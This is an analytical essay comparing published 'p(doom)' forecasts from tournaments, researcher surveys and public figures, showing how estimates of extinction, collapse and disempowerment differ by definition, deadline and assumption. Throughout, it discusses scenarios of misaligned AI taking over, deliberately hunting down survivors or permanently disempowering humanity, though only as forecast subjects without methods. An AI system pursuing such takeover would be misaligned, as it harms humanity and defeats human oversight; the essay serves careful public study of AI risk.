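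The gap is narrower for AI than for other dangers. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 and only a 0.074 percent chance of causing extinction, a ratio of 54 to 1. They thought an AI catastrophe was less likely than a nuclear one, but much more likely to cause extinction if it happened. Scott Alexander suggests in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that this is because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

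The gap also shrinks for later dates. Superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe 100 times as likely as extinction by 2030, 24 times as likely by 2050 and less than six times as likely by 2100. That makes sense if they expected later AI systems to be better at reaching people in remote places. But with estimates as small as one in a million, it would be unwise to rely on the exact ratios.

Both questions are about deaths, so neither measures dystopia. A world dictatorship that killed 5 percent of humanity and lasted forever would not count as a catastrophe or as extinction. A reader of the results guessed that a forecast of existential catastrophe would have fallen between the two figures. It could just as well have been higher than both, since humanity could permanently lose power without anyone dying. Another reader asked the institute to include authoritarian takeover, dystopia and permanent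 loss of control in future tournaments.

The institute's definition of "extinction" is also slightly loose. It would include a case where 4,000 people survived, though by Vermeer's estimate they might be enough to revive the species.

### How much weight the tournament can bear

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the institute also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and scored them on their accuracy. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.088 percent and catastrophe at 1.82 percent, making catastrophe about 20 times as likely. The top-scoring fifth of experts, only five people, gave 0.24 and 3 percent.

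This is weak evidence that the lower numbers are right. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Hadshar and the institute point out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

Readers and participants had other complaints. Several participants described teammates who made little effort, and one recalled people who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5 percent, which may have made participants reluctant to give very different estimates. Forty-two percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement,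 which has long worried about AI.

The wording of a question may affect estimates by much more than the gap between catastrophe and extinction. When the institute changed the format of a question about existential risk and gave examples of very unlikely events, the public's median answer fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million. That is a 750,000-fold drop, while the gap between catastrophe and extinction in the tournament is four- to sixfold. The gap is still more trustworthy than either estimate alone, because the same people answered both questions in the same format. A bias that multiplied both answers by the same factor would not change the ratio between them.

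Doubts about whether powerful AI will arrive only partly explain the superforecasters' low figures. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that, by 2070, AI had arrived that could cheaply replace human workers or change the world as much as that would. Even then, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from any cause, not just AI, was 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. The experts' medians were 6 and 7 percent.

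Alexander had previously put the chance of extinction from AI alone at 33 percent, and he found it awkward that both groups' estimates were so far from his own and those of people he trusted. He wrote that Ord gave extinction by 2100 a 16 percent chance, 16 times the superforecasters' figure for all causes. But Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, so Alexander repeated the mistake in the Phys.org headline, and some of the sixteenfold gap comes from comparing two different events.

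### Sceptics and worriers over a thousand years

The two groups still disagreed widely after the tournament, so the institute brought some of them back to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 22 people debated the question for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The organisers expected the other eleven to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Many of this second group were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

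The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". In such a collapse, the population stays below 1 million, or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. After weeks of reading and video calls, the sceptics' median forecast had moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent.

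Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the distance between the groups tells us nothing about opinion in general. It is more useful to see how each group's answer changes as the event gets broader. These are the medians, in percent:

| Event caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12 | 20 |
| More than 60 percent of people die within five years, before 2100 | 1 | 32 |
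| Any of a wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 7.6 | 35 |
| Any of the same outcomes within a thousand years | 30 | 40 |

The wider set includes extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

The two groups give similar probabilities in the last row, as Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise. But the sceptics' increase from 0.12 percent to 30 percent reflects both a wider event and a longer period, which the third row separates. Widening the event while keeping the 2100 deadline multiplies the sceptics' probability by about 63, and extending the deadline by nine centuries multiplies it by another four. For the concerned group, widening the event raises the probability by only three-quarters, and extending the deadline hardly changes it. So the gap between extinction and other bad outcomes this century is very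 large for the sceptics and small for the concerned group.

The sceptics' thousand-year figure is imprecise. Their medians were 7.6 percent before 2100, 12 percent for the following century and 20 percent for the rest of the period, which add up to about 40 percent. Their median for none of these things ever happening was 70 percent, which implies a 30 percent chance that at least one would. Medians don't have to add up, but the ten-point difference shows how rough these estimates from eleven people are.

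The groups also disagreed about which cause of extinction was more likely. The concerned group's median estimates were a 12 percent chance that an AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 and a 0.5 percent chance that people would use AI to do so. Sceptics considered misuse slightly more likely, at 0.03 percent compared with 0.02 percent for an AI acting intentionally.

The sceptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about one outcome. They gave a 4 percent chance that misuse of AI would push average well-being below 4 out of 10 by 2100, while the concerned group gave 2 percent. Participants treated the outcomes as mutually exclusive, so a future that ended in extinction couldn't also count as one with low well-being, but that would account for only a little of the difference. This is the closest the project came to asking about a dystopia run by people, but it is not very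 close, because well-being could fall for a decade and recover, and people in a comfortable dictatorship might rate their lives quite highly.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, though three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Some participants didn't think this displacement would be bad, so the dates aren't forecasts of a harmful loss of control. They do help explain why the sceptics spread their risk over so many centuries.

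The sceptics' timetable may have been too slow. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. If the sceptics also moved their other dates earlier, some of the risk they assign to later centuries would fall in this one, and most of that risk would be of outcomes other than extinction.

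### What the definition left out

When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the project in March 2024, Greenblatt objected that its definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the outcomes he expected from an AI takeover. In the takeovers he considers typical, some people survive and the economy grows enormously, so neither population nor economic output falls below the institute's limits. Someone with his views who gave an AI takeover a 20 percent chance would therefore have answered 5 percent.

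The institute replied that it had wanted a definition closer to Ord's. But after interviewing experts, it couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred, and its advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the danger. That may have been true for the people it recruited. Their median estimate of the chance that more than 60 percent of people would die was 32 percent, so most of them evidently expected AI catastrophes to be far deadlier than Greenblatt did.

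The exchange shows why forecasters have produced so many numbers about deaths, which a judge can count, and so few about lost power.

### The institute's panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about both mass death and democratic decline, and it published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Many of the forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, while in the slow scenario it is only a capable assistant.

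| Event | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills over 10 percent of people within five years, by 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| The same, by 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

These are the experts' medians. A month earlier, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that human-level AI existed. If that happened, the midpoint estimate for the date was 2050. The rapid scenario is therefore faster than most of them expected, and their overall figure for a catastrophe by 2100 is probably between 2 and 10 percent.

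The panel's political forecast is more pessimistic. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. If AI advances rapidly, the median expert sees about a 25 percent chance that at least four of the ten will be authoritarian by 2040. That is five times the chance the experts gave to an AI catastrophe by 2050 in the same scenario, even though the political forecast covers ten fewer years.

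This fits the idea that AI is more likely to damage politics than to kill people on a huge scale. But the forecast, like the Metaculus one about American democracy, measures something well short of a permanent concentration of power. Two new authoritarian states would still leave six large democracies, and either of the two could become a democracy again. The forecast also doesn't require AI to be the cause. The published highlights don't give a separate figure for extinction, so the comparison is between democratic decline and mass death.

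Experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. They gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters, who in 2022 had given much lower odds of extinction than experts had, put this at 70 percent.

### One question for two outcomes

The largest survey of AI researchers does mention a loss of power, but always together with extinction. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, heard from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the autumn of 2023 they answered as follows, in percent:

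| What causes the extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5 | 16.2 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10 | 19.4 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5 | 14.4 |

Extinction because people can't control advanced AI is a narrower event than extinction caused by AI advances, which could also happen in other ways, such as through a war that people fight with AI weapons. The narrower event should therefore get the lower probability, but its median was twice as high.

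Different people answered each version, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Given how widely the answers varied, chance alone would typically make the two means differ by a little over one percentage point, and they differ by 3.2. The 2022 edition of the survey, with about 150 people in each group, produced the same medians of 5 and 10 percent.

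The medians exaggerate the difference, since the mean rose by only a fifth. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest change in opinion can move a median from 5 to 10. The phrase about losing control may have raised estimates by bringing a particular story to mind, much as listing causes of death raised them in Tversky and Koehler's experiment. Some respondents may also have assumed that people would be unable to control AI, and estimated only how likely that was to end in disaster.

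The time limit had little effect. The mean fell from 16.2 to 14.4 percent when the question covered only the next hundred years. That drop is in the expected direction but only slightly larger than chance could produce. Either most respondents think anything this bad would happen within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

Nearly all the respondents also answered a more general question. They assumed that AI would some day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100 percent probability among five kinds of long-run outcome. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a market on the next edition of the survey, lists the options, which run from "extremely good" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

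The last option looks broader than extinction or severe disempowerment, since it could include a cruel dictatorship in which some people stay in charge. The question also assumes very powerful AI, which should raise the estimates. Yet the mean estimate for this option was only 9 percent, with a median of 5 percent. That mean is well below the 14 to 19 percent that the same pool of people gave to extinction or disempowerment.

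Grace and colleagues note that the medians are close, and suggest that most of the "extremely bad" answers may refer to extinction or disempowerment rather than other terrible futures. The means cast some doubt on this. Some respondents may regard losing power but living comfortably as only "on balance bad", and having to divide 100 percent among five options may have lowered the figures for "extremely bad". We can't use the two questions to work out how much probability researchers give to dystopia.

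In another part of the survey, about 73 percent of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 79 percent felt the same about the manipulation of public opinion. This is only a hint of how likely they thought these scenarios were. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, a scenario can be concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and their question doesn't separate the two.

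Only 15 percent of the people invited to the survey took part. The researchers kept the invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on AI risk, and found no sign that those who answered differed much from those who didn't. Wording is probably the bigger problem. Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better than people by 2047, and of being able to do every job by 2116. Those answers are 69 years apart even though the two events are nearly the same.

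### Who answers the question

Who is asked can affect the answer more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the first question in the table. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band, about ten times the researchers' median. People who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. The difference may also reflect the word "unimpeded", which the organisers added to the question in brackets, and the great improvement in AI since 2023.

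The American public also sounds worried, even when asked only about extinction. In a 2023 survey described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9 percent agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. That figure is the share of people who agreed, so it can't be compared with a probability such as 5 percent. In the same survey, 57.2 percent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. The two shares total more than 100 percent, so at least one person in twenty agreed with both statements. These people may have been thinking of extinction through misuse of AI, or they may tend to agree with survey statements in general.

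### AI safety leaders in 2026

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. In a February 2026 survey, its organisers asked upcoming attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and nine people answered 70 or more, which raised the mean above the median.

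Several respondents commented on how extinction relates to other bad outcomes. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought the future might still go well after it. Another thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and expected the danger to come mostly from later effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. A third thought extinction would probably follow if people handed over control.

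They also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One person wouldn't count a future in which AI systems ran everything but human preferences still had a major influence on them. Another counted only futures in which few or none of humanity's values survived. Under either definition, handing the world to a well-chosen successor might not count, though it would if the word were taken literally. Two people with identical expectations could therefore have given quite different answers, and the median of 25 percent reflects their definitions as well as their forecasts.

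The organisers then asked which problems should get more money and effort. Support was strongest for work on the danger of people using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more of this work. On average, the group leaned very slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more.

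The question was about where extra effort would do the most good, so the result doesn't show that respondents think dictatorship is likelier than an AI takeover. Someone could think that misaligned AI is the greater danger and still want extra effort to go to preventing human takeover, because far fewer people work on it. A critic also pointed out that some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget, where more work on one problem means less on another, while others wanted more of everything.

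The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook, which he thought represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter listed groups that think differently, including campaigners for pausing AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. One attendee thought only about half of those groups were reasonably well represented. People who expect human-level AI to be far off are also less likely to pursue careers in AI safety, so they would rarely appear in a sample like this.

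The critic's most specific complaint was about human takeover. Before the meeting, the organisers had circulated memos by prominent people in the field, and several widely read ones argued for prioritising this danger. One organiser accepted that the memos could have had some influence, but thought many attendees had probably answered before reading them. The organiser also said that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent. If the memos did sway people, they are more likely to have affected the 43 votes for work on human takeover than the 25 percent estimate, because many attendees had been asked for that estimate long before.

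## How does the split change comparisons between published p(doom) numbers?

In March 2023, Scott Alexander listed what well-known people and groups thought the odds of an AI catastrophe were. Aaronson was at the bottom with 2 percent and Yudkowsky at the top with over 90. Alexander wanted to show that people who worry about AI disagree widely among themselves, and they do. But the list reads as if everyone had answered the same question, and several of them had not:

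| Who | Percent | What the figure describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scott Aaronson | 2 | Extinction in which the race to build generative AI plays a central part |
| William MacAskill, philosopher | 3 | Not stated |
| Median machine-learning researcher | 5–10 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
| Paul Christiano | 10–20 | Not stated, but close to his later figures for takeover and for most people dying |
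| Average person working on alignment | 30 | Not stated |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35 | Not stated |
| Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy | 50 | Apparently AI takeover, if powerful AI arrives very soon |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 90 | Everyone dies |

The researchers' 5 and 10 percent are the medians for two wordings of one survey question, not the ends of a range of opinion. Alexander warned that Karnofsky had answered only "a somewhat related question". Karnofsky had written in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover below 10 percent or above 90, assuming powerful AI came soon. The midpoint of that range is 50 percent.

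Aaronson's and Christiano's estimates on the list appear to differ by at least a factor of five. But a month later, Christiano put the chance that most people would die at 20 percent. If one in ten such disasters killed everyone, that would be consistent with Aaronson's 2 percent. Christiano thought the chances of extinction and of most people dying were fairly close, so part of the gap is real. But readers can't tell from the list how large that part is, and the list leaves out the much higher odds Aaronson gave to existential catastrophes in general.

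### Wikipedia's table

Wikipedia's article on p(doom) has a table of estimates from about 40 people. Its footnotes explain some of the figures, but a reader who looks only at the percentages will misjudge who agrees with whom.

Three people are listed at 50 percent. Christiano's figure is for humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a figure in October 2026 that assumes someone creates superintelligence. Emad Mostaque, who co-founded Stability AI, wrote only that his p(doom) was 50 percent.

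The table lists both Andrew Critch and David Duvenaud at 85 percent. Critch, an AI safety researcher, means human extinction within about 25 years. He assigns 35 percentage points to extinction through a loss of control and 50 to extinction through a slower process in which industry stops serving people and eventually leaves no room for them. Four months after the interview the table cites, Duvenaud gave Wiblin a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, which people might survive.

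Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given two p(doom) figures. His own impression is above 50 percent, but he lowers it to 10 to 20 percent after accounting for other people's views. Comparing his lower figure with someone else's unadjusted one would make him look less worried than he is.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, puts his p(doom) at 20 percent. He started with a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human level within a decade and a more than 50 percent chance that AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying the two gives more than 25 percent, so he must have adjusted the result. A copy of the table on another site lists Bengio at 50 percent, which may be one of his inputs mistaken for his answer.

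Dates can mislead too. The table gives May 2025 as the date for the estimate of 5 to 50 percent from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The cited source is a question-and-answer session from 2011, which a Wikipedia editor looked up in May 2025.

The table has a new entry for Aaronson as well. In an October 2026 interview, he gave 5 to 50 percent, depending on the definition of doom. According to the footnote, he was counting all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. This range isn't directly comparable to his earlier 2 percent, because AI no longer has to be a central cause and doom may no longer mean extinction. His odds of the original event may well have risen, given how much his view of AI has changed, but the new range doesn't show by how much.

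### Four questions to ask of each figure

*List of p(doom) values*, kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, warns that the figures often come with no time horizon. Its examples of doom include a takeover, a new biological weapon, a nuclear war, and a cyberattack that makes society collapse. Comparing two figures therefore requires knowing which event each describes, by when, what role AI must play in it, and what the speaker is assuming.

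Where the answers differ, the laws of probability usually give a limit instead of an exact conversion:

| If the figures differ in | Then |
| --- | --- |
| Event | The chance of extinction can't exceed the chance of any outcome that includes it |
| Date | The chance by 2050 can't exceed the chance by 2100 |
| AI's part | The chance with AI as the main cause can't exceed the chance with AI involved in any way |
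| Assumptions | The overall chance is at least the conditional chance multiplied by the chance that the assumption holds |

Take Irving's 50 percent, and suppose that superintelligence has an 80 percent chance of being created. He gave no such number, so this one is only for illustration. If S stands for the creation of superintelligence, his overall chance of doom must lie between two limits:

P(doom given S) × P(S) ≤ P(doom) ≤ P(doom given S) × P(S) + 1 − P(S)

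That gives 40 to 60 percent. The figure would be 60 percent only if doom were certain even if nobody ever built superintelligence, which hardly anyone believes, so it is probably close to 40 percent.

Conditions also matter when comparing Christiano's recent statement with his earlier estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him in September, when he joined OpenAI's board, as expecting that people will permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it "without more robust alignment". "Expect" suggests a chance above 50 percent. His 2023 estimate of a 22 percent chance of takeover assumed that people would do their best to prevent one. He had put the chance of takeover by human-built AI at about 50 percent if people made no effort to prevent it, which is closer to the situation he described in September. His overall estimate may have risen since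 2023, but we can't tell from this statement.

Converting one time horizon to another requires an assumption about how the danger is spread over time. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, distinguishes risks that recur every year, such as an asteroid strike, from the risk of a single event, such as an invention. Suppose someone gives extinction a 10 percent chance in the next ten years. If the risk stayed the same in every decade, the chance over fifty years would be:

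1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

If all the danger came from the first few years of superhuman AI, and those years fell within the decade, the fifty-year figure would still be 10 percent. Unless we know how the speaker thinks the risk is spread over time, we can say only that the fifty-year figure is at least 10 percent.

### A worked case

In a 2026 forum discussion, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35 percent. The questioner had asked for his odds of human extinction. Shlegeris answered that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt, his colleague, about what would follow a takeover. Greenblatt's estimate is a 25 percent chance of extinction, so:

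0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 9 percent

The 9 percent covers takeovers within the next ten years, but Greenblatt counts extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover. When the same questioner asked about timing, he replied that he imagined most deaths coming within a few years, but that full extinction might take considerably longer. On Shlegeris's figures, the chance of extinction through takeover in the next decade is therefore at most 9 percent. The chance of extinction from AI at any time is at least 9 percent, because later takeovers and misuse would add to it.

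Greenblatt also expects about half of all people to die, on average, if AI takes over. Multiplying that by the 35 percent chance of a takeover in the next ten years gives an expected loss of 17.5 percent of humanity.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, drew wide attention in September 2026 by putting the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. This can't be compared directly with Shlegeris's 35 percent, which is for a different event. Shlegeris's number for extinction within ten years is at most 9 percent, plus whatever he would add for causes other than takeover. That addition is probably small, because he calls takeover the main reason he expects mass deaths this decade. Hubinger therefore appears to be more worried than Shlegeris about extinction in that period.

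The order could easily be wrong, since Greenblatt's later comments suggest that the chance of extinction if AI takes over is closer to a third, which would raise the 9 percent to about 12. Either way, the large gap between 35 and 10 is gone. Hubinger may also think a takeover is more likely than Shlegeris does. If Hubinger accepted Greenblatt's 25 percent and expected extinction only through takeover, he would have to put the chance of takeover above 40 percent.

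Axios writes that other prominent people have echoed Hubinger's position for years. Hinton has given AI a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, where Hubinger works, gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Amodei's number is the highest of these, but he may not be more worried than Hubinger, because his phrase could include a dictatorship or a disaster with many survivors, and he gave no deadline.

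### People who gave more than one figure

Someone who gives two figures has done part of the conversion already. These are recent examples, in percent:

| Who | Broader outcome | Narrower outcome | Narrower as a share of broader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vitalik Buterin, August 2025 | Doom: 12 | Extinction by 2050: at least 9 | At least 75 |
| A LessWrong commenter | Doom: 60 | Extinction by 2050: 10 | 17 |
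| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover within ten years: 35 | Extinction as a result: 9 | 25 |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI wipes out humanity, or its potential is lost in another way: 44 | AI wants to wipe out humanity and nobody can stop it: 20 | 45 |
| Matthew Adelstein | Extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI: about 10.6 | The same, but only from misaligned AI: 2.6 | 25 |
| Noah Smith, December 2025 | Collapse of civilisation: about 1 | Extinction: 0.1 | 10 |
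| Noah Smith, early 2026 | Extinction or collapse: about 10 | Not given | – |

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave his figures on *Doom Debates*, a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira. The commenter in the second row thought the two figures were unreasonable together, since they imply that extinction by 2050 makes up at least three-quarters of his p(doom). The commenter pointed out that powerful AI might arrive in 2045 and take nine years to kill everyone, which would count as doom but not as extinction by 2050. Buterin may also define doom more narrowly than most people do, because PauseAI notes that an earlier figure of his referred specifically to an AI takeover.

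Yet Buterin and the commenter give almost the same odds of extinction by 2050, at least 9 percent and 10 percent, although their p(doom)s of 12 and 60 percent make them look far apart. Shlegeris also gives 9 percent, but over a longer period. Buterin and the commenter disagree about how likely it is that the future goes badly but people are still alive in 2050.

The blogger Adelstein multiplied the probabilities of five steps to reach a 2.6 percent risk from misaligned AI. He gave about an 8 percent chance that AI would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. The two add up to about 10.6 percent if they don't overlap. He describes the 2.6 percent as the risk of "extinction" in one place and of AI "killing or disempowering everyone" in another. Because both figures may include disempowerment, his figure for extinction alone could be anywhere from almost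 nothing to about 10.6 percent.

Adelstein also asks himself whether he can be confident, at odds of ten to one, that a p(doom) of 20 percent is unreasonable. He gives that figure as the researcher Carl Shulman's estimate. If it covers every way AI could lead to doom, Adelstein should compare it with his own 10.6 percent. The two estimates would then differ by a factor of about two instead of nearly eight.

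In Shapira's *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, from February 2026, the political streamer Steven Bonnell, known as Destiny, put the chance of having no humans left in a hundred years below 1 percent. He put the chance of an event that left under a tenth of humanity alive below 5 percent. Both figures covered all causes, including AI. In the same conversation, he said he was 90 percent optimistic that people could keep control of AI more capable than their own brains and survive, explaining that as a human he had to be.

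Wikipedia lists his p(doom) as 5 percent. That number comes from the end of the conversation, where Shapira seems to have asked about doom from AI in the next twenty years. A reader could easily confuse it with the earlier answer about mass death, which covered a longer period, more causes and a more precisely defined event.

### How much Noah Smith changed his mind

Smith, an economist with a widely read blog, told Shapira in December 2025 that total extinction had a 0.1 percent chance. A few months later he returned to the podcast with a figure of about 10 percent, in Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*

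The 10 percent is for extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and Smith said his earlier figure for collapse would have been about 1 percent. The tenfold increase in the title therefore compares roughly matching events, unlike the hundredfold increase from 0.1 to 10 percent.

The cause had changed as well. In December, Smith was thinking about a superintelligence that might decide to kill people, which he still thinks is very unlikely. He now worries more about people giving orders to powerful AI agents, such as an angry teenager who has them design a hundred deadly viruses and order them from a laboratory. When Shapira asked what he would have said a year earlier, Smith first answered about 10 percent. He explained that he would have reached the same number if he had known then what AI agents would be like. So his estimate for the old danger has hardly moved, and most of the increase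 comes from one he hadn't considered properly.

Shapira also asked whether anyone would be left. Smith expected survivors but didn't know whether they could rebuild, since the fossil fuels and metals they needed might no longer be accessible. Shapira suggested a 5 percent chance of unrecoverable doom. Smith wouldn't endorse that figure, saying he didn't understand the question well enough.

Shapira puts his own p(doom) at about 50 percent and doesn't expect survivors. His figure is five times Smith's, but the gap widens when both figures cover only catastrophes without a recovery. If half of the catastrophes Smith counts allowed a recovery, as Shapira suggested, Shapira's figure would be ten times Smith's.

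### Which disagreements remain, and which rankings change

Alexander and Christiano provide the clearest case of a disagreement that disappears. In *My AI Opinions*, written in 2026, Alexander gives his p(doom) as 20 percent, down from about 33 in 2023. Wikipedia lists Christiano at 50. Alexander's number is the chance that the first AI systems people can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a further 30 percent chance that humanity permanently loses its potential some other way, through partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a war or engineered disease on the way to superintelligence. His total is therefore:

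0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30) = 44 percent

Christiano's matching figure in 2023 was 46 percent, and he put the chance of most people dying at 20 percent. His numbers are nearly the same as Alexander's for both events, although Alexander gives his p(doom) as 20 percent and Christiano gives his as 50. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because Alexander's assume that AI gets too powerful for people to stop, while Christiano's cover the ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete. Some of Alexander's other disasters would also kill everyone, so his odds of extinction are probably somewhat above 20 percent.

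Alexander doesn't count every dictatorship as doom, either. He thinks things would probably go fine in most cases even after a successful coup, because a secure ruler in a world of plenty would have no reason except sadism to be brutal. Someone who counts any permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe would need to add those cases to his 44 percent.

The split changes Smith's place in a ranking the most. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he calls it inevitable that AI will disempower humanity and says he has always expected something posthuman to replace us eventually. He hopes for a future in which AI systems run civilisation and look after people who are comfortable but no longer matter much. His p(doom) of 10 percent excludes such a future because he doesn't consider it a catastrophe.

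According to *Quick polls on AGI doom*, many longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, would count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly. By that standard, Smith's p(doom) would be close to 100 percent, level with Yudkowsky's and about twice Christiano's. If doom means that everyone dies, Smith's number is near the bottom of the list, far below Yudkowsky's. His ranking changes because he believes humanity is certain to lose power but unlikely to die out, so the change doesn't depend on small differences between rough estimates.

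Some disagreements remain even when the figures are matched to the same outcome. Yudkowsky's p(doom) is above 95 percent, and he expects everyone to die. Adelstein's 2.6 percent also includes outcomes where people survive but are disempowered, so his figure for death alone can't be higher than that. He traces much of the gap to whether ordinary training methods will avoid catastrophic misalignment. He puts the chance that they will at about 70 percent, and he reads Yudkowsky and Soares as putting it near zero. This disagreement is about how AI training works, so changing the definition of doom doesn't remove it.

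Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts his p(doom) below 0.01 percent and considers doom less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where everyone answered the same question about extinction from AI by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. Different definitions can't explain a gap that size, though they can explain why one person says 12 percent and another says 60.

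### Are the numbers too soft to convert?

Many published p(doom) numbers may be too imprecise to use in calculations. Axios writes that inside an AI lab, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Some critics go further and see a p(doom) mainly as a signal that the speaker belongs to a group that takes AI risk seriously. Multiplying two such numbers would then give a precise-looking but meaningless result.

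There is good evidence for this objection. Smith reached his 10 percent partly by arguing with AI models. Their estimate started at 1.5 percent and rose to 10 as he raised more considerations, but he couldn't get it much higher. Alexander says his figure should be a few points above 20 percent without an international pause in AI development and a few points below if a pause is possible. He rounds both to 20, and admits he may be attached to a number that doesn't sound too high or too low. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* gives a figure about five times the 3.38 percent its writer had published just over a year earlier, so the second decimal place probably means little.

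Anyone who ranks two p(doom) numbers assumes that they refer to the same event, which is often a larger error than the imprecision of the numbers. In December 2025, Smith's figures for extinction and for the collapse of civilisation differed by a factor of ten. Even if each was wrong by a factor of two, confusing them would probably be more misleading. The laws of probability still limit someone's estimates even when those estimates change from day to day, as Christiano's do.

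Katja Grace, who led the large survey of AI researchers, gives a more general reply in *How do we make uncertainty usable*. She argues that people act on uncertainties even though very few come with clear frequencies. When investors think a company may go bankrupt, its share price falls and many people change their decisions. Even a patient with a common disease can't read off a prognosis from a million earlier cases, because no patient is perfectly average. One reader objected that traders who misjudge a bankruptcy lose money, while researchers risk nothing by stating a p(doom). That is a good reason to doubt the numbers' accuracy, but less of a reason to avoid matching them, since an opinion can be wrong and still be worth reporting correctly.

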